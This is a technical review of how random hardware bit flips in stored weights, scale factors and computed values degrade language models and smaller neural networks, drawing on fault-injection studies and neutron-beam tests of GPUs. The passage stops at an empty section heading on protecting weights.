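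The software multiplies the integer by a scale S to get the real weight, so the error in the weight is S times the number of steps. If the zero point is 0 and S maps the layer's largest weight to 127 steps, one flip causes an error of at most about the size of that largest weight, and two flips cause at most about one and a half times its size. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that infinity and NaN cannot occur, because every bit pattern stands for an ordinary integer.

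### Scale factors

These limits hold only if the scale S is intact. Software often stores S as a floating-point number and uses it for many weights, so a flip in its exponent changes all of them at once. For example, an FP16 scale of 0.001 and a stored integer of 20 represent a weight of 0.02. If the scale's top exponent bit flips, S becomes about 65.6 and the weight becomes about 1,311. This matches the earlier FP16 example, except that every other weight using this scale also grows by the same factor.

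Flipping the adjacent pair is even worse here. Scales are often smaller than 1/128, in which case bit 13 is 0 and flipping it makes the error larger. The scale of 0.001 becomes about 16,800, and the weight of 0.02 would become about 336,000, which is more than FP16 can represent.

How often a fault hits a scale depends on how many weights share it. Bacellar and colleagues consider a layer of n weights with one scale and one zero point. If these take up B_w, B_S and B_Z bits respectively, a random flip hits the scale or zero point with a probability of

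(B_S + B_Z) / (n · B_w + B_S + B_Z)

In a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 INT8 weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, about one bit in 3.4 million belongs to the scale or zero point. A corrupted scale multiplies every weight in the layer by the same factor, and a corrupted zero point shifts them all by the same amount. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that quantized weights remain safer than floating-point weights on average, despite these rare failures.

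Large language models often use smaller groups, which makes a damaged scale more likely but limits how many weights it affects. If 128 four-bit weights share a 16-bit scale, the scale takes up 3% of the bits. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) tested single flips in one layer of Llama-3-8B. A flip changed one weight in the unquantized model, but 70 in a version compressed with AWQ, a common quantization method. An experiment that flips bits only in the stored integers misses errors in the scales.

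Microscaling formats, described in *Cruella* (2026), use an 8-bit scale for each block of 32 values. In the smallest format, each value has four bits and lies between −6 and 6 before scaling, so a flip in one value does limited damage. But the scale is a power of two, and all eight of its bits are exponent bits. A random flip in a block lands in the scale about 6% of the time. If two random bits of the scale flip, one of them is the top bit a quarter of the time. For a scale below 1, flipping the top bit alone multiplies all 32 weights by 2^128. If the next bit also flips from 1 to 0, the factor is still 2^64.

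## Measured effects on language models and smaller networks

### How one wrong weight spreads

A language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so a layer's inputs form a matrix X with one row for each token. Its outputs form a matrix Y, also with one row for each token and with one column for each output value. Every token uses the same weights. An error Δ in the weight w_kj therefore shifts output j of every token i by x_ik · Δ, and the whole of column j can go wrong. The next layer combines all the columns of Y. If its weights are v_jl, then, leaving aside any operation between the two layers, its outputs change by

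change in z_il = x_ik · Δ · v_jl

One wrong weight can corrupt the next layer's entire output for every token. Sun and colleagues traced an example by flipping the top bit of one weight in block 10 of a language model. Extremely large values filled one column of the affected layer's output and then the whole output of the next layer.

A computational fault starts with one wrong value, y_ij. In the next layer, it affects only row i, which belongs to a single token. Tokens exchange information only in the attention part of each block, so the error cannot reach other tokens before the next block. In a second trace by Sun and colleagues, a normalization layer masked the error before it reached the next block. These layers rescale each token's values to a standard size, which limits how large an error can become, but they cannot restore the original values if the error is much larger than those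 values.

Weight faults and computational faults differ less while a model generates its answer, because it then processes one token at a time and the input matrix X has a single row. A wrong weight corrupts one value in the layer's output, as a computational fault does, but the wrong weight does so again for every later token.

Results from Huang and colleagues fit this account. They injected single bit flips into three models running in FP16: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (called Phi below), a 7B chat model from DeepSeek, and Google's Gemma 7B. They used 13 tasks and made ten injections per question. The table shows the average accuracy loss in percentage points, calculated from their results for seven English multiple-choice tasks and four generative tasks, two in mathematics and two in programming.

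| When the fault starts | Multiple choice: weight | Multiple choice: computed value | Generative: weight | Generative: computed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| First token | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| A later token | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

During prefill, when the model reads the whole prompt, weight faults do more harm than output faults on both kinds of task. Output faults do more harm when the faults start at the first token of a multiple-choice answer. That token is usually the answer, so only one row of the layer's output matters, and a weight fault tends to cause a smaller error in that row. For example, the same bit flip changes an FP16 weight of 0.02 to 1,311 but an output of 0.5 to 32,768. The layer also multiplies the weight by an input that may be well below 1, which would shrink the error further.

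On generative tasks, a weight fault that starts at the first token lowers scores by 2.9 points instead of 0.4, which suggests that the wrong weight stays in place while the model generates the rest of the output. If so, faults that start in prefill should do at least as much harm, but they lower scores by only 2.5 points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

The effect of a fault also depends on the layer it hits. When Huang and colleagues injected computational faults at the first token, accuracy was lowest for faults in the last three or four blocks, where few layers remain to dampen an error. Within the last block, the most sensitive layer was the one that compresses each token's values back to the model's normal width. Faults there lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 7 to 10 points. The layer that expands the values was the least sensitive. They conclude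 that expansion dilutes an error and compression concentrates it. Another possible reason is that the compressing layer's output goes directly into the values that the block passes on, while an error in the expanding layer must first pass through another multiplication.

### Losses on different tasks

Sun and colleagues made their 13 million injections mainly in Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They used five multiple-choice benchmarks and four generative ones covering school mathematics, translation, summarization and questions about a text. They compared one flip in a computed value, two flips in a computed value and two flips in a stored weight. The study can compare weights with computed values, but it cannot show how much damage a second flip adds in a weight because it did not test single flips there.

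Sun and colleagues express each loss as a share of the fault-free score, so a fall from 80 to 76 counts as 5%. The average loss across all three kinds of fault was 2.28%. Computational faults did less harm than weight faults, so the average for weight faults alone must be higher. The largest loss, 13.09%, came from weight faults in Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% under the same conditions.

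The average loss on GSM8K was only 3.85%. If this average counts both models and all three kinds of fault equally, weight faults account for nearly all of it, and computational faults cause a loss of only about 0.2%.

The worst loss is close to 12.5%, which is the chance that two random bit flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit. This loss would be expected if flipping that bit always ruined the answer and all other faults were harmless, which is plausible in BF16, the usual format of Qwen2.5-7B. By the same reasoning, flipping that bit ruined the answer about three quarters of the time in Falcon3-7B.

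Performance fell by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative tasks. Sun and colleagues explain that a fault can change the scores of the options without changing which one is highest, whereas a wrong token in a written solution can cause errors in every later step. Multiple-choice scores also fall less because a ruined model can still pick the right option by chance. If a model's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 70% to 25% whenever a fault hit the top exponent bit, its relative loss would be 8%, rather than the 12.5% expected if accuracy fell to zero. Even if weight faults caused the entire loss on multiple-choice tasks, the relative loss from those faults would be only about 5%, so some damaged models must still have done better than guessing.

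The average change on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, was 0.04%, but computational faults raised scores considerably. A fault can raise a score if it moves the model away from a wrong answer it would otherwise have chosen.

Sun and colleagues found that models withstood faults better on GSM8K when they wrote out their reasoning than when they were told to give only the final number. Computational faults during the reasoning barely changed the results, because the models sometimes recovered from a wrong token. Weight faults still lowered performance by roughly 10%, and by more without the reasoning. A version of Llama3.1-8B trained for summarization also withstood weight faults better than the original model. Sun and colleagues suggest that this training improves a model's grasp of sentence structure, though they did not test that explanation.

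### Garbled and subtly wrong answers

Sun and colleagues divided the wrong answers on GSM8K into distorted outputs, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens that a user would probably notice, and subtly wrong outputs, which read normally. In one subtly wrong output, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step, and the error carried through to the final answer.

Weight faults distorted the output in 13.28% of cases, compared with 0.89% to 1.21% for computational faults. The weight-fault rate is again close to 12.5%, the chance that a double flip hits the top exponent bit, which suggests that most such hits distort the output. Falcon3-7B produced fewer distorted outputs than Qwen2.5-7B, which helps explain its smaller loss.

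Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in most conditions; the exception was weight faults in Qwen2.5-7B. But Sun and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one, not with the model's fault-free answer, so the subtly wrong group probably includes problems the model would have failed anyway. In the runs with computational faults, most of the subtly wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes, since these faults hardly changed the scores.

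*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* describes a similar progression as the bit error rate rises. The study used competition mathematics and programming problems and repeated each setting ten times. At the lowest rates, wrong answers were mostly fluent but illogical. As the rate rose on the mathematics problems, answers mixed languages or stopped early, and finally became strings of malformed tokens. Huang and colleagues also saw the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese after a fault.

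Results at the lowest rates, however, show little about hardware errors. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of 10^(−12) gives about 0.1 flips per run. Roughly nine runs in ten would have no flips, and any wrong answers in those runs would have other causes. At 10^(−9), the same model would have about 112 flips, seven of them in top exponent bits. Above this rate, every corrupted output on the programming problems consisted of malformed tokens. At such rates, nearly every faulty weight has only one wrong bit.

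### Bit positions

In both groups of wrong answers, faults whose highest flipped bit was bit 14 formed the largest share. This is partly because Sun and colleagues group double flips by their highest bit. Of the 120 possible pairs, 14 have bit 14 as their highest, five have bit 5, and none has bit 0, so high bits would account for more wrong answers even if every pair were equally harmful.

Three quarters of all bit pairs include neither bit 15 nor bit 14, but flipping these pairs in weights caused hardly any distorted outputs. The number of pairs in each group therefore cannot explain the distorted outputs.

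Huang and colleagues tested each bit separately, using computational faults during prefill. On BoolQ, flipping bit 14 lowered Phi's accuracy from 84% to 62.79%. If only bit 14 mattered, random flips would lower accuracy by one sixteenth as much, or 1.33 points. They lowered it by 1.29 points, so bit 14 alone could explain the loss.

Chai and colleagues found the same tendency when they corrupted 32-bit values inside a running GPU program. With 500 injections per position, flips in bits 0 to 12 had little effect, and bits 30 and 31 were the most sensitive. Between bits 16 and 28, the probability of a crash or forced stop ranged from 17% to 33.4%. They tested only every fourth bit up to bit 28, so they skipped bit 14. If a register held two 16-bit numbers side by side, bit 14 would be the top exponent bit of the lower one, so the low positions may not all be safe.

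Moving a flip up by one bit position can turn it from harmless to harmful. Mubarik and colleagues flipped one bit position in 1% of the FP16 values they targeted in Llama-3-8B, mainly attention scores. Perplexity rose from 6.64 to 7.01 for bit 11 but to 98.6 for bit 12. Across 16 models, including image generators and speech recognizers, the six lowest bits of FP16 and the four lowest of BF16 could flip without serious harm. With two adjacent flips, at least the five lowest bits of FP16 and the three lowest of BF16 remained safe. These limits come from the text-to-image generators, while the language models tolerated flips in the lowest nine or ten bits of FP16.

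### Number formats

Sun and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in three number formats and found that FP16 was the most resistant to bit flips, followed by FP32 and then BF16. Huang and colleagues report the same order, with quantized integers more resistant than all three. FP16 is more resistant because its short exponent limits how large a corrupted weight can become.

FP32 has the same exponent range as BF16, so its advantage probably comes from how the experiments count faults. Two random flips in a 32-bit weight hit the top exponent bit 6.25% of the time, half as often as in a 16-bit weight. But an FP32 model takes up twice as much memory, so if faults occurred at a fixed rate per bit, it would have twice as many and the advantage would disappear.

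Results on GSM8K also point to a difference between FP16 and BF16. Single flips in Phi's FP16 weights during prefill reduced its score by a relative 2.8%. Since 6.25% of these flips hit the top exponent bit, slightly under half of those would have to ruin the answer to explain the loss. For double flips in the BF16 models, the corresponding share was about three quarters in Falcon3-7B and nearly all in Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their number formats.

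Quantizing the weights to integers prevented most of the damage from double flips. Sun and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B made with GPTQ, a common quantization method. Under double flips, both versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free performance on four multiple-choice benchmarks, although quantization had already lowered that performance slightly. The flips were in the quantized weights, not in their shared scale factors.

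### One flip against two

Huang and colleagues directly compared single and double bit flips, which the larger study did not do. They flipped one or two random bits of a weight in Phi during prefill and ran all 13 tasks. Average accuracy was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two.

They do not give a fault-free average next to these numbers, but averaging their fault-free scores for the individual tasks gives 65.54%. From that baseline, one flip lowers the average by about 1.6 points and two flips lower it by about 3.6, or 2.3 times as much. The single-flip average also matches the mean of their separate results for weight faults in prefill, which confirms that the fault-free scores are the right baseline.

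The measured loss from two flips is half a point larger than the roughly 3.1 points expected from the doubled chance of hitting the top exponent bit alone. In FP16, one might expect the loss to slightly less than double, because flipping bit 13 can cancel much of the damage from flipping bit 14.

Chance could account for the half point. Huang and colleagues give no margin of error for the averages, but one can be estimated cautiously. HumanEval, one of the programming tasks, has 164 problems, which makes 1,640 runs at ten injections each. At an accuracy near 50%, its margin of error is about 2.4 points. If all 13 tasks were that small, the average over them would have a margin of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a margin of about 0.95. The measured difference of 2.05 points is well above that, so two flips very probably do more harm than one. How many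 times more is much less certain, and the data are consistent with a simple doubling.

This estimate treats the runs as independent, although ten runs on the same problem are related. Some of the experiments also appear to have been noisier than the estimate implies. In the test of separate bit positions, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 80.46% to 92.89% for bits other than 14. The upper value is almost nine points above the fault-free score in the main results. Random flips are very unlikely to improve a model that much, so that test probably used a small or different set of questions.

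Huang and colleagues describe the trend as consistent across all benchmarks. If this means that every score was lower with two flips, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 8,000. But the comparison covers only one small model, one number format and faults that begin in prefill. The gap could be different in BF16, where a second flip rarely offsets the damage from the first.

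### Model size

Model size has no clear effect on sensitivity to a single fault. Sun and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and found similar losses in all of them. The models share a design and were probably trained on similar data, so the result may not extend to other model families.

Even when each fault causes the same loss, a larger model is less reliable in use if the error rate per bit is the same, because it has more faults. The 32-billion-parameter version takes up about 21 times as much memory as the smallest one, so it would have about 21 times as many faults. Sun and colleagues also warn that larger models are increasingly vulnerable to memory faults, which makes sense if they mean the whole model rather than the effect of each fault.

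At a fixed bit error rate, larger models generally get more flipped bits because they have more weights. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, some larger models began to fail at lower error rates than several smaller ones, although differences in design and ability also contributed. Errors in the attention and feed-forward layers did the most damage. The embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, was the most robust component, probably because a wrong value there matters only when the text contains the corresponding token.

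### Mixture-of-experts models

The two main studies disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models withstand weight faults better than ordinary models on multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues compared an eight-expert model built on Llama 3.2 with the ordinary 3-billion-weight version. The mixture-of-experts model was slightly more vulnerable on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC, but more resistant in translation and question answering.

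Huang and colleagues also used ARC to compare Phi with Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the same series with 41.9 billion weights. They found Phi-3.5-MoE more resistant. The table gives the accuracy lost to weight faults, in percentage points.

| Task and stage | Phi | Phi-3.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, prefill | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| ARC, first token | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, prefill | 2.33 | 1.50 |
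| BoolQ, first token | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Their explanation is that only 20% to 30% of the experts are active on these tasks, so many faults hit weights that the model never uses. Sun and colleagues start from a similar number but reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, each token uses two of the eight experts, so a faulty expert processes about a quarter of the prompt's tokens. Attention then spreads the error to other tokens and can change which experts they use in later blocks.

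The right explanation depends on how evenly a model distributes tokens among its experts. If the model routed each token of a 100-token prompt to two of eight experts at random, nearly every expert would process some of the prompt, and almost no fault in an expert would stay hidden. Many faults can stay hidden during prefill only if the same few experts handle most of the prompt. If 20% to 30% is the share of experts active for one token rather than for a whole prompt, it cannot explain the advantage in prefill.

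Other differences could matter. Phi-3.5-MoE has about 11 times as many weights as Phi and scores five points higher on ARC without faults, so its correct answers may have a larger lead over the alternatives. Sun and colleagues used a model published by an individual Hugging Face user, and its experts may divide the work differently. They also injected two flips instead of one. They used only 100 questions per benchmark and the gaps are small, so the disagreement may partly be noise.

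The studies agree more closely on generative tasks. Sun and colleagues explain that after the first pass, each new token uses only a few experts and takes the rest of its context from stored results, so a faulty expert affects only some new tokens, whereas a faulty weight in an ordinary model affects all of them.

Both groups single out the router, the small layer that chooses the experts. When Sun and colleagues injected double flips only into routers during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs. In 47.4% of those runs, or about 37% of all runs, at least one output token changed. Translation quality fell by around 2%, so many of the changed tokens must have been harmless. Huang and colleagues warn that a single router error can severely degrade an answer, but add that random faults rarely hit routers, because they hold less than 0.1% of a model's weights.

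### Earlier tests on smaller networks

Researchers compared single-bit and multi-bit upsets in smaller networks before they turned to language models, but the multi-bit upsets usually involved more than two bits. In *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference*, Khoshavi, Sargolzaei and colleagues (2020) injected between one and 100 upsets into image classifiers with one- or two-bit weights, each flipping either one bit or a burst of eight. Bursts did more harm, and in the worst case 100 of them lowered accuracy by 19.25%, although the average loss was negligible.

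The experiment compared two conditions, one with eight times as many flips as the other. A burst of eight bits covers eight one-bit weights or four two-bit weights, so most of the extra flips landed in other weights. The experiment therefore cannot show whether two flips in one weight are worse than two flips in separate weights.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested three standard image classifiers in FP32. A single random flip in a weight changed a correct classification to a wrong one in 1.8% to 2.4% of cases, and flips in the top exponent bit caused at least 99.5% of these errors. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32 (3.1%), so 58% to 77% of flips there caused a misclassification. Weight faults did more harm than faults in computed values, because these networks apply each weight at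 many places in an image.

Geissler and colleagues then injected ten faults per image, restricted to the sign and exponent bits, and each network misclassified at least half of the images. Ten independent faults would have roughly this effect, since a single fault under the same restriction caused an error in about 7% to 10% of cases.

The closest of these experiments to the two-bit weight fault used triplet networks, which learn to place similar images close together. Wang, Niknia and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Tolerant Triplet Networks for Training and Inference*, flipped ten bits, either in ten different FP32 weights or all in one, and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percent on four image datasets.

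| Images | Ten flips in ten weights | Ten flips in one weight |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.765 | 2.459 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.157 | 2.611 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.460 | 1.932 |
| SVHN | 2.967 | 2.030 |

Ten flips in one weight did about a quarter less harm on average than ten flips spread across different weights. The expected number of flips in a top exponent bit is the same in both cases, but spread-out flips can damage several weights at once.

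Wang and colleagues also report that more than 95% of the harmful trials included a flip in the exponent. For trials with ten flips in one weight, this is weak evidence that the exponent caused the harm, because ten random flips in a 32-bit number hit at least one of its eight exponent bits 97% of the time.

With only two flips, it should matter much less whether they share a weight. Two flips in one 16-bit weight hit the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, while two flips in different weights hit at least one top exponent bit 12.1% of the time. Most random pairs in a protected memory word fall in different weights, but an experiment that puts both flips in the same weight should give a reasonable estimate of how often random pairs cause a very large error.

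## Whether flipped bits in software resemble real hardware errors

Flipping two bits of a weight is a useful experiment only if the second flip changes the result and if real hardware errors roughly resemble flipped bits. Researchers have studied both conditions, mostly in programs other than language models.

### One flip or several in ordinary programs

Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2017) made the largest comparison of single and multiple flips in *One Bit is (Not) Enough*. They used 15 ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting words, finding edges in images and calculating checksums. Their tool flipped one to 30 register bits per run. In half of the experiments, it flipped a bit just before an instruction read the register, to imitate a particle striking the register. In the other half, it flipped a bit just after an instruction wrote its result, to imitate an error in the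 arithmetic. Multiple flips fell either in the same register or up to 1,000 instructions apart.

Each campaign consisted of 10,000 runs of one program with one combination of settings, so the 2,700 campaigns with multiple flips took 27 million runs. The researchers counted a silent data corruption whenever a program finished normally but any bit of its output was wrong. In 92% of the campaigns, multiple flips caused no more silent corruption than a single flip did. In the other 8% they caused more, by up to 17 percentage points in a program that solves equations. The rate of silent corruption usually peaked with two or three flips.

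Most of these differences were small. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors* (2020), the same researchers report that only about 2% of the multi-flip campaigns exceeded the single-flip rate by more than 5 percentage points.

Their explanation is that extra flips tend to crash the program. Many registers hold memory addresses, and a flip in the upper part of an address usually makes it point outside the program's memory, so the hardware stops the program before it can silently return a wrong result. When the tool corrupted an address that a load instruction was about to use, flips in the upper 47 bits caused an early crash about 93% of the time, versus about 26% for the lower 17 bits. About three quarters of all runs crashed before the tool had injected every planned flip.

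This explanation does not apply to weights, because a program never uses a weight as an address. A second flip in a weight can therefore add to the damage without making a crash more likely. The two programs that crashed least often after a single flip are the closest comparison to weights. In both, several flips in one register caused clearly more silent corruption than a single flip did.

The researchers' method of counting errors also hides some of the effect of a second flip. If one flip already makes the output wrong, a second cannot raise the count. A language model gives the same answer despite most small errors, so a second flip matters when it turns a small error into a large one. That fits the test by Huang and colleagues, in which two flips in a weight reduced accuracy about 2.3 times as much as one did.

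Few of the campaigns resembled a two-bit weight fault, since only 30 of the 2,700 flipped exactly two bits of a single register. The researchers also excluded stored memory because ECC protects it against single and double flips. Sun and colleagues included memory protected by the same kind of code, so the two groups differ over whether detecting an error counts as protection.

Chai and colleagues tested several flips in language models, but in separate instructions. On average, one flip caused a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip had an independent 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight would cause one in

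1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 ≈ 86%

of runs. The flips therefore seem to have acted almost independently. Crashes accounted for most of the increase, while silent corruption grew slowly or levelled off, much as in the ordinary programs.

### Neutron beams on running GPUs

Neutron-beam tests need no fault model, because the particles strike whatever circuits lie in their path. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) used such tests in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* to check whether common fault models, including single and double flips, might be "too naive". They exposed two NVIDIA GPUs, an older K40 and a V100, to about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The natural rate at sea level is about 13 per square centimetre per hour.

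The GPUs ran matrix multiplication and several image networks, including two versions of the object detector YOLO. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam. Fewer than one run in 1,000 produced an error, so two particles are very unlikely to have caused errors in the same run. The exposure was equivalent to more than 380,000 years of operation under natural radiation.

One particle often corrupted many numbers. In the results of matrix multiplication, most errors affected more than one value. The researchers found wrong values alone, along a row or column, in rectangular blocks, and scattered through the output. A GPU runs its threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32 called warps, and all threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. A particle that disturbs the circuits that schedule or synchronize these threads can corrupt a whole block of the output.

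ECC corrected many errors that began in registers and caches, but it could not correct errors from the scheduling and arithmetic circuits. With ECC on, silent errors on the K40 fell by only 14% to 22%, depending on the network. In the first version of YOLO, the share of silent errors that changed the detected objects rose from 8% to 61%. By these figures, such critical errors became about six times as frequent with ECC on. Correcting memory errors should not make critical errors more frequent, so the percentages may be based on small numbers of errors. The finding that many critical errors came from circuits without ECC is more plausible than the exact figures.

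The researchers then tried to reproduce the beam results by injecting faults into the V100's instructions with a modified version of NVBitFI. They used four kinds of fault:

- one flipped bit in the result of an instruction
- a random value in place of the result
- random values in all 32 threads of a warp
- zeros in all 32 threads of a warp

In matrix multiplication, a single flip always corrupted exactly one output value, while most beam errors corrupted more than one. Faults across a whole warp usually corrupted a block of values. In YOLOv3, a mix of all four kinds of fault caused critical errors 3.53 times as often as single flips alone in FP16, and 8.66 times as often in FP32. The percentage of errors that were critical was also close to that in the beam tests.

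Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did not inject double flips, so they did not test that part of their criticism directly. Even if a second flip in the same value doubled the rate of critical errors, as it doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit, the mix would still cause critical errors about 1.8 times as often as double flips in FP16 and 4.3 times as often in FP32.

The close match with the beam results is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers gave all four kinds of fault equal weight, injecting 2,000 of each, but they had not measured how often each kind occurs in a real GPU. In FP32, zeros across a warp affected the output in only 4.0% of injections, while random values across a warp had a critical error rate of 50.1%, so a different mix could have given a very different result. They also injected faults only while the network processed images on which the beam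 had already caused critical errors, which may have raised the rate.

### Flipped bits inside a register

Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at NVIDIA, examined individual wrong values more closely in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*. They put a K40 with ECC switched on in a neutron beam and ran test programs that each repeated one type of instruction. The integer addition program, for example, calculated a series of about 45 sums and kept each in its own register. If the last sum was wrong, the program saved all the registers, so the researchers could find the instruction where the error began and see which bits had flipped.

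For the register errors traced to the arithmetic circuits, the table shows the share with each number of wrong bits in the result.

| Instruction | One bit | Two bits | Three or more bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer addition | 77% | 11% | 11% |
| Integer multiply-add | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Floating-point addition | 19% | 40% | 40% |
| Floating-point multiply-add | 0% | 37% | 63% |

None of the errors in floating-point multiply-add, the basic operation of a network layer, was a single flip. However, the percentages come from very few errors. The published rates and error margins are consistent with a total of about 27 across the four instructions: ten single flips, eight double flips and nine larger errors. Double flips therefore seem fairly common in arithmetic results, but the differences between instructions could easily be due to chance.

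One of the larger errors affected the same register in two threads. Other particle strikes corrupted an instruction's result in all 32 threads of a warp, leaving two flipped bits, a random value or a zero in each. Hari and colleagues think the particle in these cases damaged the instruction itself, which all the threads then executed.

The second level of their model measures what each error pattern does to a complete program. In more than 115,000 injection runs, one and two flips in a register had similar effects, but random values often did not. The researchers then combined the results of both levels to estimate a program's rate of silent data corruption:

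R = s · Σ_n f_n · Σ_m r_nm · p_nm

Here f_n is the share of the program's instructions of type n, and r_nm is the rate at which the beam produced error pattern m in instructions of that type. p_nm is the probability that this pattern makes the final output wrong, and s accounts for how quickly the program issues instructions.

For four programs that the researchers also ran in the beam, the estimates agreed with the measured rates within the margins of error. Leaving out either level made the estimates worse. When the researchers assumed that every wrong register spoils the output, they overestimated the rate more than tenfold for six programs. When they injected simple flips without the beam data, two of the five programs ranked most vulnerable were different.

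Software injection can therefore give realistic failure rates if it starts from measured errors. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* reached a similar conclusion with a much larger exposure, equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural operation. Its predicted rates of silent data corruption were mostly within a factor of five of the beam measurements. That is accurate enough to separate very fragile programs from robust ones, but not to show whether one or two flips is the better model if the choice changes the result only about twofold, as it did for Huang and colleagues.

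### Application, instruction and circuit level

The level at which a tool injects faults can change the results considerably. Esposito and colleagues injected application-level faults by flipping single bits in the weights of three image classifiers, and at most about 10% of these faults changed a classification. Up to 31% of instruction-level faults did, and up to 47.5% of the instruction-level faults in registers crashed the program.

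The choice of level also changed which of three software protection methods performed best. For one network, MobileNetV2, the paper's results section and conclusion contradict each other on which method was best at each level, but in both accounts the best method differs between the two levels.

Part of the gap arises because the instruction-level faults were permanent. A stuck bit in an arithmetic unit could corrupt every calculation that passed through it, whereas each weight flip changed only one number. Esposito and colleagues therefore also compared the levels at similar bit error rates. The table shows the accuracy of the unprotected networks at a rate of about one in 100,000.

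| Network | Flips in weights | Stuck bit in an arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 75.5% | 86.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 66.6% | 34.3% |
| ResNet18 | 30.7% | 67.3% |

Weight flips did more harm in two of the three networks. Application-level injection is therefore not always too optimistic, even though it misses crashes.

Another limitation of flipping weights is that it can imitate a wrong number but not a number stored in the wrong place. In instruction-level tests on language models, Chai and colleagues traced the causes of 200 silent corruptions and found that 89% began with a wrong number and 11% with a wrong address. In one case, the GPU calculated a correct result but stored it in the wrong place.

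Results from the different levels agree better on which bits matter. As in application-level experiments, Chai and colleagues found that the top exponent bit had the largest effect. Flipping it in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 caused silent corruption in up to about 24% of runs, compared with about 1% or less for the lower positions they tested.

Circuit-level simulation gives the strongest evidence that simple flips in computed values are a poor model of real hardware errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 63 small test programs on a simulation of a data-centre GPU's logic gates, using more than three million simulator hours. About half of the wrong output values were zero, and 1% were infinite or "not a number". The remaining 48% had other patterns of flipped bits, and single flips made up no more than 40% of these in any part of the GPU. Tung and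 colleagues criticize fault-injection tools that offer only one flip or two adjacent flips.

They also found that errors hit exponent bits less often than mantissa bits. Experiments that choose bits at random may therefore exaggerate how often a flip in a computed value causes an enormous error. But real errors often flip more than two bits, so overall the experiments could either overstate or understate the damage.

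The large share of zeros depends partly on the set-up. The output memory initially held zeros, so any value that the faulty GPU never wrote counted as a zero. In a running language model, this memory might hold old data. The simulated faults were also permanent, with a connection in the logic stuck at 0 or 1. Tung and colleagues accept that researchers can represent transient faults as flipped memory bits, so their results are not a direct test of soft errors.

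In related work, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the design of the H100, collected more than 6,000 error patterns, and reproduced them in software while training language models. In one example, a stuck bit in a matrix-multiplication unit corrupted three-by-three patches of values, always at the same bit position. In another, a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

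Tyagi and colleagues classify the experiments by Sun and colleagues as not hardware-accurate. This describes the computational faults fairly, since they changed one or two bits of a single value. The label is less informative about the weight faults, because a simulation of permanent defects does not show which memory cells a particle would flip.

### Errors in logic and errors in memory

The beam tests of running GPUs were not designed to study errors in stored weights. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues excluded main memory from their evaluation. When they switched off ECC on the K40, they used a beam only two centimetres wide to avoid hitting its memory chips. Hari and colleagues ignored the uncorrected errors that ECC reported. Their model also omits multi-bit upsets in protected SRAM, because interleaving can make them correctable.

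The criticism of bit flips as a fault model therefore applies much less to memory than to logic. If a particle flips two cells that hold bits of the same weight and ECC does not catch the error, the network receives a weight with exactly those two bits inverted. The error has not yet passed through scheduling or arithmetic circuits, which could turn it into a zero or spread it across 32 threads. The two-bit weight fault describes this event accurately, although ECC makes the event rare on data-centre GPUs.

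The criticism does apply to the computational faults in language-model experiments. One of Sun and colleagues' main conclusions was that weight faults did more harm than computational faults, but each of their computational faults hit only one value, while real logic errors often corrupt many. If language models respond as YOLOv3 did, the experiments underestimate the harm from logic errors, and the true difference between the two kinds of fault could be smaller or even reversed.

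A weight can also be corrupted on its way from memory to the arithmetic units, because some of the buffers in between have no ECC. If a bit flips while a weight moves from one cache to another, every instruction that reads the new copy receives the wrong value. Hari and colleagues ran two additional beam tests that repeatedly loaded data through this part of the GPU. Apart from crashes, they saw only single flips, each in the result of one instruction, and they cautioned that the many layers of buffers need more testing. This limited evidence favours the single-bit model over the two-bit one for weights in transit, where ECC may not remove single flips.

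## Protecting weights when single-bit correction is not enough

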